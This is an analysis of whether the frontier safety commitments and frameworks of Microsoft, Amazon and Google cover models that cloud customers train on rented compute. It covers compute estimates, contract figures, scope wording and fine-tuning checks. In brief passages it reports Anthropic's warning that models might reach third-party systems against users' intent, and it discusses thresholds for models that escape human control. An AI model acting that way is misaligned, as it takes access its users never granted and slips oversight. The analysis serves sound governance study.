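# Do the frontier safety commitments of Microsoft, Amazon and Google cover the models their cloud customers train?

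## Training a frontier model on another company's cloud

Cloud companies own large data centres and rent out the computers in them. The biggest are called hyperscalers. Three of these, Microsoft (through Azure), Amazon (through AWS) and Google (through Google Cloud), develop their own AI models and also rent computers to other developers, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Some of these customers train frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at least as capable as the most advanced existing ones.

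On 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, the UK and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments). Nine of the signatories listed in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) are American: Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The other seven are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, Zhipu.ai from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, when the UK government last updated its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

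Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework, a document on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have all done so. Judging by what they have published, their promises mostly do not cover models that customers train on rented machines. The companies wrote their frameworks for their own models, with limited exceptions, mainly for fine-tuning (the further training of an existing model) and for other developers' models that they sell. We found no published duty to review a customer's own training. Most contracts between hyperscalers and their largest customers are confidential, however, and one of them could contain such a duty.

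### What happens in a training run

A language model consists mainly of a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. A training run is the computation that sets them, and it lasts weeks or months. Thousands of chips work through a huge body of text in small batches. For each batch, the software measures how badly the model predicted the next token (a word or a piece of one) and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After this first stage, developers usually train the model further on narrower material, such as example answers or programming problems that software can check automatically.

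Developers and regulators measure the size of a run in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, an addition or a multiplication, and the size of a run is the total number of them. For the usual kind of language model there is a handy approximation:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N counts only those. The 6 is the sum of about two operations per parameter per token when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the software works out the correction. A hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

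The same total can be calculated from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the operations each can do per second, the share of that speed it actually reaches, and the length of the run in seconds. Suppose the developer rents 16,000 chips with a top speed of 10^15 operations per second and gets 40% of it. Together the chips do 6.4 × 10^18 operations per second, and the run takes about 65 days. The developer can use either method, but a cloud company that knows only what it rented out has to use the hardware method, and has to guess the 40% and whether all the chips were working on one model.

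In a cluster of that size, parts break all the time, so the software saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals and restarts from the latest one after a failure. Checkpoints matter for safety because each one is a working model, though less capable than the final one. Testers can load a checkpoint and measure what it can do before training ends, and anyone who steals one can load it too.

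A model can be dangerous before its developer releases it to outsiders, partly because it can be stolen. In the prospectus it filed in October 2026 for its initial public offering, Anthropic warned that insiders or hackers working for states could get at its proprietary data, including information about its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A model may also cause harm by itself. Anthropic warned investors that its models might gain access to third-party systems against their users' intent. That warning was about its models in general, but the risk can arise before release because developers commonly let models run programs and use tools in the later stages of training and in tests. A developer can also use an unreleased model to help build the next one, and Anthropic conceded that new models might then arrive too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard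 them.

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as archived in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, includes a clause on assessing risk "before and during training" where appropriate. Whether that clause covers training by cloud customers is a separate question.

### Four relations between a hyperscaler and a model

What a hyperscaler can know about a model, and do about it, depends on its part in the making.

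The cloud company may build the model itself, as Google does with Gemini. Google's own staff choose the data, write the training code, keep every checkpoint and decide on release. A company's safety framework is clearly meant to cover this case.

The cloud company may run managed training, in which it operates the training software and the customer supplies the data. Amazon offers this through Bedrock, its service for using and adapting AI models. A customer uploads examples of the behaviour it wants and picks a base model, which Amazon's software then fine-tunes. These jobs are normally tiny compared with training a frontier model from scratch. But Amazon decides which models customers can adapt and keeps the tuned copy in its own system, so it has the technical means to test it.

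Model hosting means offering a finished model, often another company's, to users through the cloud. In October 2026 OpenAI agreed to put its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in Google Cloud's catalogue, the Model Garden, according to The News International's *OpenAI partners with Google Cloud to sell flagship AI models to enterprises*. The catalogue also includes Gemini, Claude and some 200 other models, and at first only selected customers can use GPT-6 Astra, according to Punto Informatico's *Nuovi modelli AI di OpenAI anche su Google Cloud*. Google can refuse to sell a model it has concerns about, but only after the model has been trained.

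The remaining arrangement is raw compute rental, in which the cloud company provides chips, storage and network, and the customer runs its own software on them. Anthropic's use of AWS is probably the best-known case. Wealth Professional's *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation* calls AWS the developer's "primary training and cloud partner". *Anthropic signs $35B cloud deal with Nvidia-backed provider* (De Andres, 2026), citing a Wall Street Journal report, says Anthropic has committed more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of further AWS capacity. Developers now buy computing by the electric power it draws, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Because Anthropic supplies the code and data, Amazon may know a good deal about the power and cooling but nothing about what the model can do.

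Claude also shows how a cloud company's role can change from renting out chips to selling the model trained on them. Anthropic trains Claude on chips rented from Amazon, and Amazon then sells the finished model to its own cloud customers. If Amazon checked Claude before selling it, the check would come after Amazon's data centres had already helped to train it. Renting out the chips did not in itself require an earlier check.

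### Who rents from whom in late 2026

Anthropic is the best documented of the large developers because of its prospectus. It has promised minimum payments to Microsoft, Amazon and Google whether or not it uses the capacity, and all three have invested in it or pledged to. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) gives the sums below for Amazon and Google, and for the promised payments to Microsoft. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists Microsoft's November 2025 pledge to invest.

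| Hyperscaler | Anthropic's minimum spending with it | Its investment in Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $110 billion, through 2036 | about $18 billion, with up to $15 billion more on conditions |
| Google | at least $114.5 billion, through 2033 | about $23 billion, with $20 billion more tied to targets |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | up to $5 billion pledged |

Accounts of these figures differ. The Wall Street Journal, working from a draft, reported $111 billion for Google and $31 billion for Microsoft, as quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentator's close reading of the filing. The commitments have also grown very fast. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that Anthropic had $54.6 billion in non-cancellable computing commitments at the end of 2025, and more than $417 billion in long-term commitments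 by early 2026.

Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, estimates that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gives $9.7 billion for research and development alone. That is more than Downing's total, so the two figures must cover different things, but both sources put research spending far above spending on customers. Research includes experiments and internal use as well as large training runs, but developing new models, rather than serving existing ones, appears to have been the main use of Anthropic's computing.

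In the filing, as reported by Bloomberg and relayed by Hindustan Times, Anthropic describes the cloud providers as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors" and warns that they can see its prices and commercial terms and might favour their own models. Sales through the three companies' cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. A developer that worries about a competitor seeing its prices would presumably worry much more about letting that competitor examine a checkpoint.

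Anthropic's strategic business partners mainly hold Class N stock, which has no voting rights except where the law requires them, according to the cover pages of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). thezvi counts Google and Amazon among the holders. So if either company has a say over what Anthropic trains, it would have to come from a contract rather than its shares.

Anthropic also rents from much smaller clouds, and it can be hard to say whose cloud it is using. It has a $35 billion agreement with Lambda for about 350 megawatts in Texas. According to De Andres, Hut 8 is developing the site, the chipmaker Nvidia holds the lease, Lambda provides the cloud service and Anthropic is the customer. A $45 billion agreement with Nscale covers another 460 megawatts in West Virginia. In other deals, a company set up solely for the deal borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic,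 with the chipmaker Broadcom backing the debt. The first of these raised $35 billion, Hindustan Times reports. According to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centres. That would move part of its training off other companies' clouds.

OpenAI has not yet published a prospectus, and its arrangements are harder to establish. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), which tallies signed computing contracts at face value, puts OpenAI's at $730.4 billion. About $300 billion of that is with Oracle, a cloud company outside the big three, and $250 billion is with Microsoft. Amazon has $248 billion in contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic together. According to Dina's *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (2026), OpenAI has since added TensorWave, a smaller provider that will supply 457 megawatts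 of AMD chips over six years. Microsoft remains OpenAI's main cloud partner, as Punto Informatico notes, though no longer its exclusive one, and is also a large shareholder. We can learn from these contracts who supplies OpenAI, but not whose machines trained a given model, and a developer with this many suppliers can move its training from one to another.

Microsoft, with $70.9 billion, and Meta, with $65.2 billion, are the next two buyers on the list, some way behind, by AIStockWire's count. Microsoft rents out Azure but is also a tenant in other companies' data centres, so a hyperscaler's own model is not necessarily trained on its own computers.

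Oracle, Lambda, Nscale and TensorWave supply this market but were not among the original 16 signatories at Seoul. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, was one of the 16. It makes the Grok models, which compete with Claude, and Kahn reports that it also rents computing capacity to Anthropic. This puts it in much the same position as Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

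## Whose models the Seoul commitments and the three company frameworks cover

The word "their" mostly determines whose models the Seoul commitments cover. In the text that the UK government published, the signatories undertake to develop and deploy "their frontier AI models and systems" responsibly. The word appears again in the headings on managing risk and on accountability, and in paragraph I, where the signatories promise to assess the risks that their models and systems pose. On an ordinary reading, each company answers for the models it makes.

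The Seoul commitments define frontier AI but not "their", "develop" or "deploy", and they never mention cloud services, customers or rented computers. Any argument that they cover customers' training therefore depends on how one interprets those undefined words. Even where the commitments plainly apply, they require a signatory to assess its model before and during training only "as appropriate".

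### The widest reading of the text

Paragraph IV best supports a wider reading. It covers what the signatories do when a model reaches the thresholds they have set for intolerable risk. It first refers to "their model or system", but in its last sentence the organisations, in the extreme, "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation (a measure that reduces the risk) can keep the risk below the thresholds. Without the word "their", the promise may cover anyone's model, as long as the signatory is the one developing or deploying it.

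On that reading, hosting a model could count as deploying it. Amazon's customers reach Claude through Amazon's own service, Bedrock, so Amazon arguably has a part in deploying it. Amazon would then have promised to stop selling access to Claude if the model's risks were above the thresholds and nobody could reduce them.

The context counts against this. The last sentence describes the extreme case of a process that the earlier sentences set out for the signatory's own models, and the drafters probably did not bother to repeat the word. But the word "systems", which appears beside "models" almost everywhere in the text, also supports the wide reading. If Microsoft builds an assistant on a model from OpenAI, the assistant is Microsoft's system even though the model is not. A promise to assess "their" systems would then oblige Microsoft to assess OpenAI's model, at least as it behaves inside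 the assistant. This seems right, and it means the text covers some models from other developers without stretching the wording much.

None of this brings raw compute rental under the commitments. A cloud company does not deploy a model that a customer is still training. If the customer later runs the finished model on rented chips with its own software, the customer deploys it. The wide reading would therefore have to rest on "develop". Claude could not exist without what Amazon supplies, but the same is true of chip makers, including Nvidia, which joined the commitments after the summit. If supplying the means of training counted as developing, Nvidia would have promised to assess a large share of the world's frontier models, and it is hard to believe any signatory meant that. The duties also depend on having control over the model. Paragraph III gives "modifying system behaviours" as an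 example of a mitigation, and a company that only rents out chips cannot modify the behaviour of a customer's model.

Owning part of a customer does not change this. Google is a large investor in Anthropic, apparently without voting rights, but calling Claude one of Google's models would stretch the ordinary meaning of "their".

One promise in the Seoul commitments does fit a cloud provider fairly well. The signatories affirm a list of best practices that includes investing in cybersecurity to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights", and the text does not specify whose weights. A cloud company might reasonably read this as a promise to protect the checkpoints that customers keep in its storage, but it can protect them without knowing what the models can do. The list also includes red-teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses, and again the text does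 not specify whose models. But endorsing red-teaming as a general best practice falls far short of accepting a duty to red-team a competitor's unfinished model.

The signatories also wanted to prevent severe harm, and a cloud company would be working against that aim if it kept renting chips to a customer it knew was training an intolerably dangerous model. This is a fairly strong argument for a new promise, but it is harder to read into the existing one, because each developer signs for itself. Anthropic and OpenAI both signed, so they have already promised to assess Claude and GPT-6 Astra.

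Coverage is weakest when a cloud customer has not signed the Seoul commitments, or has signed them but not published a safety framework. As of the December 2025 copy of *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, six signatories had yet to publish a framework, including Mistral AI, Inflection AI and Zhipu AI. If one of them had rented a training cluster from a hyperscaler at that time, it would have had no published framework of its own, and the hyperscaler's would almost certainly not have covered the training run.

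### How the companies define their own models

The commitments are voluntary, so a court is unlikely to rule on what "their" means. The best evidence is how the signatories have applied the word, and for Microsoft, Amazon and Google that means looking at their safety frameworks.

Amazon defines its scope most clearly. Its Frontier Model Safety Framework covers "frontier models developed by Amazon", and the passages on thresholds, safeguards and launch decisions use this phrase or "Amazon frontier model". Amazon did not develop Claude, so the framework does not cover Claude when Amazon sells it or while Anthropic is training it. The wording is also narrower than the Seoul text because it defines the scope by models alone. An Amazon assistant built on Claude would be Amazon's system, but the model inside it would fall outside the framework.

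Amazon writes about AWS at length in its framework, mainly to explain how well it protects the models that Amazon itself trains there. It also mentions that AWS teams look for abuse and fraud on the cloud and "block or evict bad actors as needed". The framework describes no closer supervision of cloud customers than this, and it does not include testing their models.

Amazon's framework dates from February 2025 and still appears to be current. Amazon promised to revisit it at least once a year and to update it as necessary, so it need not publish a new version every year. A December 2025 copy of METR's index marks the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as updated, but not Amazon's. That copy predates Microsoft's latest revision, so it could also predate a newer Amazon version, but none seems to be public.

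Google's definition is less direct about whose models it covers. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated to version 3.1 on 17 April, defines frontier models in its glossary as general models with high-impact capabilities that "near or exceed those of other Google models". The word "other" makes sense only if the model in question is also Google's, though a very literal reader might count a new Claude that Anthropic trained on Google's chips if it were better than every Gemini. Google DeepMind's safety page also applies the term to "our most powerful foundation models", which supports limiting it to Google's own models.

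A customer's training run also fits none of the glossary's definitions of deployment. An external deployment is a release "to entities outside of Google", and an internal deployment is a release to Google's employees only. When a customer trains a model on Google Cloud, Google releases nothing, and its employees do not get the model. GPT-6 Astra in the Model Garden is a harder case, because Google makes that model available to outsiders. The definition of external deployment might include it if read alone, but the framework applies to deployments of "models" in the glossary's sense, and GPT-6 Astra is not one of Google's models.

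Google's glossary defines all checkpoints and versions that come mainly from the same original training run as one model, so a model exists under this definition before the run ends. Customers' unfinished models are therefore outside the framework because of whose models they are, not because they are unfinished. If Google extended the framework to customers' models, the definition would already include those still in training.

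### Microsoft's two descriptions of its scope

Microsoft's wording is the hardest to interpret. The February 2026 version of its *Frontier Governance Framework* "governs first party frontier model development at Microsoft", meaning the development of Microsoft's own models, such as MAI Thinking 1, a reasoning model presented in Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1*. But this phrase occurs only in an appendix, in two nearly identical paragraphs on loss of control and harmful manipulation, risks that Microsoft is still working out how to measure. In the main text, Microsoft applies its first test to "any model that is in scope for frontier model requirements under applicable laws", and gives the laws of the EU, California and New York as examples.

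The phrase "any model" needs a limit, because taken literally it includes a frontier model that a rival trains in its own data centre, which nobody can have meant. The limit could be "made by Microsoft" or something wider, such as "trained on Azure".

The surrounding text favours the narrower limit. Microsoft introduces the test as one for its own most advanced models, and runs it at several points during and after training, which it could do only if it had the checkpoints. The next sentence is stronger evidence, because Microsoft adds that it also runs the test when it substantially fine-tunes a model, its own or another company's. If "any model" already included other companies' frontier models, Microsoft would hardly have needed to mention them again. In the section on security, Microsoft describes itself as operating the infrastructure on which "its models" will run and train, so it evidently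 had Azure in mind but wrote only about its own models.

California's law probably supports the same reading. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve published frameworks, includes the passage of the law that requires a large developer to publish a framework for its own frontier models.

The main evidence for the other reading is the plain meaning of "any". Amazon limited its framework to its own models, and Microsoft could easily have done the same but did not in the passage that matters most. But a promise to test every customer's frontier model would be very large, with consequences for Azure's contracts and customers' secrets, and Microsoft would surely have explained how it meant to keep it. "First party" is probably the better summary, with the exception for fine-tuning.

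The framework is one part of a broader governance programme, so a duty to review customers' training might in theory be elsewhere in that programme. Its central document is Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard. Microsoft announced in *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) that it has reorganised the standard around models, platform services and applications, and around its own role in developing or deploying each. "Platform services" could conceivably include chip rental, but the announcement does not mention it. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) refers to the models, platforms and applications "we develop and deploy". Even if Azure's raw computing is such a platform, rules for how Microsoft runs a platform are not the same as a review of what customers train on it. For customers, the announcement describes tools for testing and controlling their own AI systems.

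### The trigger that Microsoft dropped

The first version of Microsoft's framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), could be read slightly more broadly. Its first test applied to any model that Microsoft's teams were optimising for frontier capabilities, that Microsoft "otherwise expects may have frontier capabilities", or whose pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) took more than 10^26 FLOP. The second and third conditions did not mention who had made the model, and the term "first party" did not appear in the document.

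A cloud company can roughly check a trigger set in FLOP from its own records. The hypothetical cluster of 16,000 chips described earlier would need about six months to reach 10^26 FLOP. Microsoft knows who has rented that many chips for that long, so without seeing any customer's code, it could have listed the customers whose models might qualify.

There is no sign that Microsoft ever applied the test to models its cloud customers train, although the wording allowed that reading. In 2025, too, Microsoft described the test as one for its own most advanced models.

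In February 2026 Microsoft replaced all of these conditions with the reference to frontier laws. According to the change log, Microsoft did this to align the framework's scope with that of regulations, and it also added a new definition of substantial fine-tuning. Microsoft probably wanted to test one set of models instead of two, and nothing in the log suggests that it was retreating from a promise about customers. But the scope now depends on legislation. If a legislature brought more models within its frontier rules, Microsoft's first test would apply to more models without any change to the framework. Whether those could include customers' models again depends on how one reads "any".

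### What a dangerous test result would stop

If Microsoft, Amazon or Google applied its framework to customers, those customers would presumably have to follow the rules that the company now applies to itself. These rules differ a good deal between the three companies.

Microsoft first tests models on benchmarks of general abilities such as scientific reasoning, software engineering and tool use. It runs these tests during and after pre-training, after later stages of training, and before deployment. A model with frontier-level results gets a deeper assessment, in which testers try to bring out everything it can do in areas such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. They may fine-tune it or connect it to other software to do this. They then rate the model low, medium, high or critical in each area, using capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a company must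 add safeguards or stop. A model that lets an expert create a highly dangerous new biological threat is rated critical. High and critical models need safeguards that bring the rating down to medium or low. If Microsoft identifies a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce, it promises to "pause development and deployment" until it can.

Amazon also evaluates its models during training, but it does not commit to stopping training after a bad result. METR compared twelve frameworks and found conditions for halting development in eight, including Microsoft's and Google DeepMind's but not Amazon's. Amazon promises only not to deploy a model that has reached one of its thresholds until the safeguards are good enough. In several places it limits this promise to public deployment or public release, so it is unclear whether Amazon's own staff could keep using such a model.

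The omission is a problem for one of Amazon's three thresholds, which a model reaches when it can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models that pose severe risks. The company that built such a model would mainly use it internally, and a rule against public deployment would not prevent that.

Google DeepMind distinguishes between misuse, where people use a model to do harm, and the dangers of models that speed up AI research or escape human control. Google requires safeguards against misuse, such as monitoring users and training the model to refuse dangerous requests, for external deployment. It states that it does not require them for internal deployment or further development. For models that reach its thresholds for accelerating or automating AI research, Google also requires safeguards before "high-risk" internal uses, such as automating that research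 or building security infrastructure, but not for further development.

For both kinds of danger, however, Google considers further development acceptable only if the weights are secure enough against theft. It recommends a security level for each of the main thresholds but may decide that a different level is adequate, for instance because that level matches what others apply to models of similar ability. METR based its finding about Google on version 3.0 of the framework. In the passage on AI research that METR quotes from that version, Google had not yet exempted further development from the deployment safeguards, so version 3.1 is at least more explicit about what training may continue.

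| Company | When it tests its own models | What it holds back if safeguards fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | During pre-training, after each main stage and before deployment | Development and deployment |
| Amazon | During training and before deployment | Deployment |
| Google | On checkpoints as appropriate; full assessment before first external deployment | External release and some internal uses; further development only if the weights are not secure enough |

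If each company applied these rules to Anthropic while Anthropic trained a new Claude on rented chips, Microsoft's version would be a real review of training. Anthropic would have to hand over checkpoints, or let Microsoft test them, at several stages, and it would have to stop the run if nobody could reduce a risk.

Under Amazon's version, Anthropic would also have to submit to tests during training, but the results would have no consequences until it was ready to release the model. Under Google's version, the full assessment could wait until just before the first release. Until then, the only hard question would be whether the weights were secure, which on rented machines depends partly on Google. Google also allows low-risk releases to a few trusted testers without a full assessment. So applying Amazon's or Google's framework to customers would add little review of training, and most of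 that review would come when Anthropic runs its own tests.

Some of the rules would not transfer at all to models that customers train. Google may judge whether a model is accelerating AI research by looking at how fast its own research is going. It has that information for Gemini because its own staff do the work. For Claude, it would have to ask Anthropic how much the model was helping its researchers, which is close to asking a competitor for its plans.

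### Protection that depends on everyone else

Google DeepMind writes in the introduction to its framework that its adoption of certain mitigations would effectively reduce the risk to society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". For a model that could fully automate the work of any of Google's teams of AI researchers, it recommends exceptional security against theft, which it says the whole field must adopt.

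Some of these relevant organisations rent computers from Google. Google could do something about the problem it describes by requiring similar protection in its contracts with them, at least in new ones, but the framework includes no such step. Google explains why others should act but not how anyone would get them to.

When Google judges whether a model's remaining misuse risk is acceptable, it may consider what other publicly available models can do and how well their developers have protected them. If a rival's model is equally capable and has few safeguards, then by Google's reasoning its own release probably adds little risk. This is sensible, since a second source of the same dangerous help adds less harm than the first, but the rival could have trained its model on Google's machines. Google would then have rented out the chips without reviewing the model, and could cite that model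 as grounds for releasing its own with weaker safeguards. There is no evidence that this has happened, but nothing in the framework rules it out.

Microsoft and Amazon measure danger in a similar way. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to the tools and models already available, and Amazon defines its thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks by the help a model gives beyond public research and existing tools. All three companies therefore judge their own models partly by comparison with other developers' models. A hyperscaler that reviewed its customers' training would have some influence over those other models, but none of the frameworks makes use of it.

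### Other signatories that rent out computers

G42, Naver, Nvidia and xAI also signed the commitments and rent out computing capacity. xAI's customers include Anthropic. The passages that METR's comparison quotes from their frameworks mostly concern the companies' own models. G42 promises to evaluate "our models" throughout their life, and xAI writes about managing the safety of "its AI models". Naver aims to evaluate AI systems every quarter, or sooner if their performance has increased sixfold, but does not specify in the quoted passages whose systems it means.

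Nvidia comes closest to a rule about training by others. It plans to restrict the fine-tuning of frontier models without safeguards in NeMo Customizer, its software for adapting models, to stop people from retraining a model on dangerous tasks or making it refuse less often. This restriction would apply to existing models adapted with Nvidia's software, but not to a new model that a customer trains from scratch on rented Nvidia chips. These are extracts, however, and the four companies' complete frameworks could contain more about customers.

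G42's halting rule would protect a cloud customer's neighbours better than Amazon's. If G42 cannot reach the security level that a model requires, it must pause further development of that model, and if it cannot reach the required level of deployment safeguards, it must restrict deployment. If the rule applied to cloud customers, the requirement to pause development would take effect during training. But G42 wrote the rule for its own models, like the rest of what METR quotes.

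IBM is another signatory with a cloud business. According to METR, by December 2025 it had summarised its existing AI governance but had not published a framework for severe risks, so there was no scope clause to interpret.

### What outside assessors compare

Independent assessments do little to clarify whose models the frameworks cover. METR compares the twelve frameworks on nine elements, none of which is scope: capability thresholds, security of the weights, deployment safeguards, conditions for halting deployment, conditions for halting development, thoroughness of testing, timing of tests, accountability and updates. METR is also not a complete outsider in Amazon's case, since Amazon thanks it for feedback on the framework.

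Other reviewers concentrate on how well the companies handle their own models. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) bases its assessment of Google on the test results of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had not reached the critical levels listed there, but it had come close enough on cyberattacks for Google to test more often and bring forward its safeguards. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review of the April 2026 update, is favourable overall but criticises the thin section on governance and Google's reliance on its own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders. That criticism would also apply to any extension of the framework. If Google reviewed Anthropic's training under the present rules, Google's own staff would decide whether a competitor's model was safe enough, and Anthropic would have even more reason than the public to want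 an independent check on the decision.

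## Fine-tuning services and other companies' models sold through the cloud

Microsoft's exception for fine-tuning is the only provision in the three frameworks that clearly applies to a model another company built. Microsoft promises to run its first test, the benchmarks of general abilities, "when Microsoft substantially fine-tunes first- or third-party models". It counts fine-tuning as substantial if it takes more than one third of the computation that went into the base model, the existing model being fine-tuned.

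If the base model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, Microsoft must run the test once the fine-tuning passes 10^25 FLOP. Developers often keep the size of their training runs secret, so when Microsoft does not know the base figure for another company's frontier model, it uses a fine-tuning threshold of one third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. On the hypothetical cluster of 16,000 chips described earlier, it would take about 18 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and about 6 days to reach the lower threshold.

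The fallback is stricter than the main rule for any base model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. If Microsoft fine-tuned the same 3 × 10^25 FLOP model without knowing how much compute had been used to train it, it would have to test the model after a third as much fine-tuning compute as under the main rule.

### What the one-third rule catches

Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below either figure. The hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters needed 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP for 15 trillion tokens. Each further token takes the same 2.4 × 10^12 FLOP, so using a third of the original computation would require a third of the text, or 5 trillion tokens. A company that fine-tunes this model on 100 million tokens of its own customer-service conversations uses 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, which is 1/50,000 of the one-third threshold. The rule applies to projects in which Microsoft puts a finished model through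 what amounts to a second large training run.

The amount of fine-tuning is a rather poor guide to danger, because a small amount can be enough to make a model stop refusing dangerous requests. Microsoft partly allows for this by repeating its deeper assessment if the risks of a deployed model change materially, and it gives "the ability to fine-tune the model" as an example of such a change. If Microsoft let customers fine-tune one of its own frontier models, it might therefore have to assess the model again, and its testers would fine-tune the model themselves to see what a customer could make it do. This is probably the closest that any of the three frameworks comes to reviewing customers' training, although Microsoft would do it in advance and with no particular customer in mind.

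The one-third rule also depends on who does the fine-tuning. Suppose Microsoft downloads an open-weight model (one whose parameters the developer has published) and spends 10^25 FLOP on training it further. Microsoft has to test the result if the base model took less than 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The rule does not apply if an Azure customer does the same training on the same chips, because the customer is fine-tuning the model, not Microsoft.

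It is less clear who trains the model in managed training, because Microsoft's software does the fine-tuning on the customer's orders. Microsoft's privacy documentation describes how Foundry, its platform for AI models, "creates a fine-tuned (custom) model" from the customer's data, which suggests that Microsoft does the work. But in a post on securing AI models, Microsoft tells customers that the results "are your models", and the customer does choose the data and decide what to do with the result. The distinction rarely matters in practice, because managed jobs are almost always far too small to reach the threshold.

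Microsoft's numbers almost certainly come from the European Commission. In its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models, the Commission treats a company that modifies an existing model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, and the original belongs to the most capable class of models, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to be in this class.

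The Commission's rule, however, applies to whoever modifies the model. The Azure customer in the example could become a provider with its own legal duties in the EU, and may well have to assess its model. Microsoft would have no obligations under its framework for the same run.

### Azure's checks on managed training

Azure automatically checks managed fine-tuning jobs, regardless of the one-third threshold. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes these checks for GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. These models are now old, and Microsoft may have changed the details since.

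Before training starts, Azure screens the customer's data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds material above a set severity level, the job fails and the customer receives a message naming the categories. After training, Azure simulates conversations with the new model and measures how often the model gives harmful answers in the same four categories. If the rate is too high, the customer cannot deploy the model. Customers cannot change the thresholds, and they do not pay for a job that fails either check.

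Microsoft also tests some Azure customers' models partway through fine-tuning, but only when the customer chooses to pause the job. Pausing produces a checkpoint, which the customer can deploy after a safety evaluation.

None of the four categories matches the dangers in Microsoft's safety framework. A customer could fine-tune a model on research papers about viruses and make it better at helping with biological weapons without the model ever writing anything violent or hateful. Another filter might catch this, but the published tests do not measure it.

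Azure's handling of confidentiality is a more useful precedent. It runs the evaluation in a private workspace reserved for the customer, does not store the training data for the evaluation, and records only whether the model is deployable. Microsoft can therefore refuse a model without its staff reading the customer's data. But it keeps hardly any information about why a model failed, so it could not easily notice, for instance, that several customers were working towards the same dangerous ability.

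Microsoft continues to check the models it sells directly, including fine-tuned versions, after deployment. It filters prompts and answers as they pass through the service and analyses them for patterns that suggest abuse. Some customers may apply to have this monitoring modified.

### Fine-tuning on Bedrock and Vertex AI

Amazon's published account of its checks is shorter, and it has changed. In the June 2026 version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon warned customers that it might bill them for fine-tuning jobs that failed its automated tests. A job could fail if the tuned model's responses were inconsistent with the base model developer's licence terms and policies. So when a customer tuned another company's model, Amazon would have been enforcing that company's rules. Amazon also reserved the right to apply its classifiers, programs that sort text by type of harm, to the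 use of models that customers had fine-tuned in Bedrock.

The late 2026 version of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* that AWS published for its European Sovereign Cloud does not mention fine-tuning. Amazon may have stopped the tests or just shortened the page.

On Google's Vertex AI, customers can upload examples and have Google's software tune a Gemini model on them. This puts Google in as good a position as Microsoft to screen the data and test the tuned model, but the fact that Microsoft runs these checks is not evidence that Google does.

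Google's framework could still cover a tuned Gemini, because its glossary counts versions from the same training run as one model, and a customer's few thousand examples add very little to Google's run. But the same definition weakens the case for a new review, because Google's full assessment is due before a model's first external deployment. If the tuned version is the same model, Google has already made that assessment.

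### Nova Forge and the models that customers finish

Amazon announced Nova Forge in December 2025 as a way for customers to build their own frontier models. The customer starts from a checkpoint that Amazon saved while training one of its Nova models, and continues training on a mix of its own data and data that Amazon selected. The checkpoint can be an early one or a nearly finished model, so the customer's data can shape the model much more than in ordinary fine-tuning.

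Whether Amazon's safety framework covers a model that a customer builds from Nova depends on who "developed" it. Amazon did the first part of the training, usually the most expensive part, so a lightly altered Nova could reasonably count as developed by Amazon. That argument weakens the earlier in training the customer takes over and the more the customer adds. Amazon advertises these models as the customers' own, which suggests that it would not regard them as its own under the framework either.

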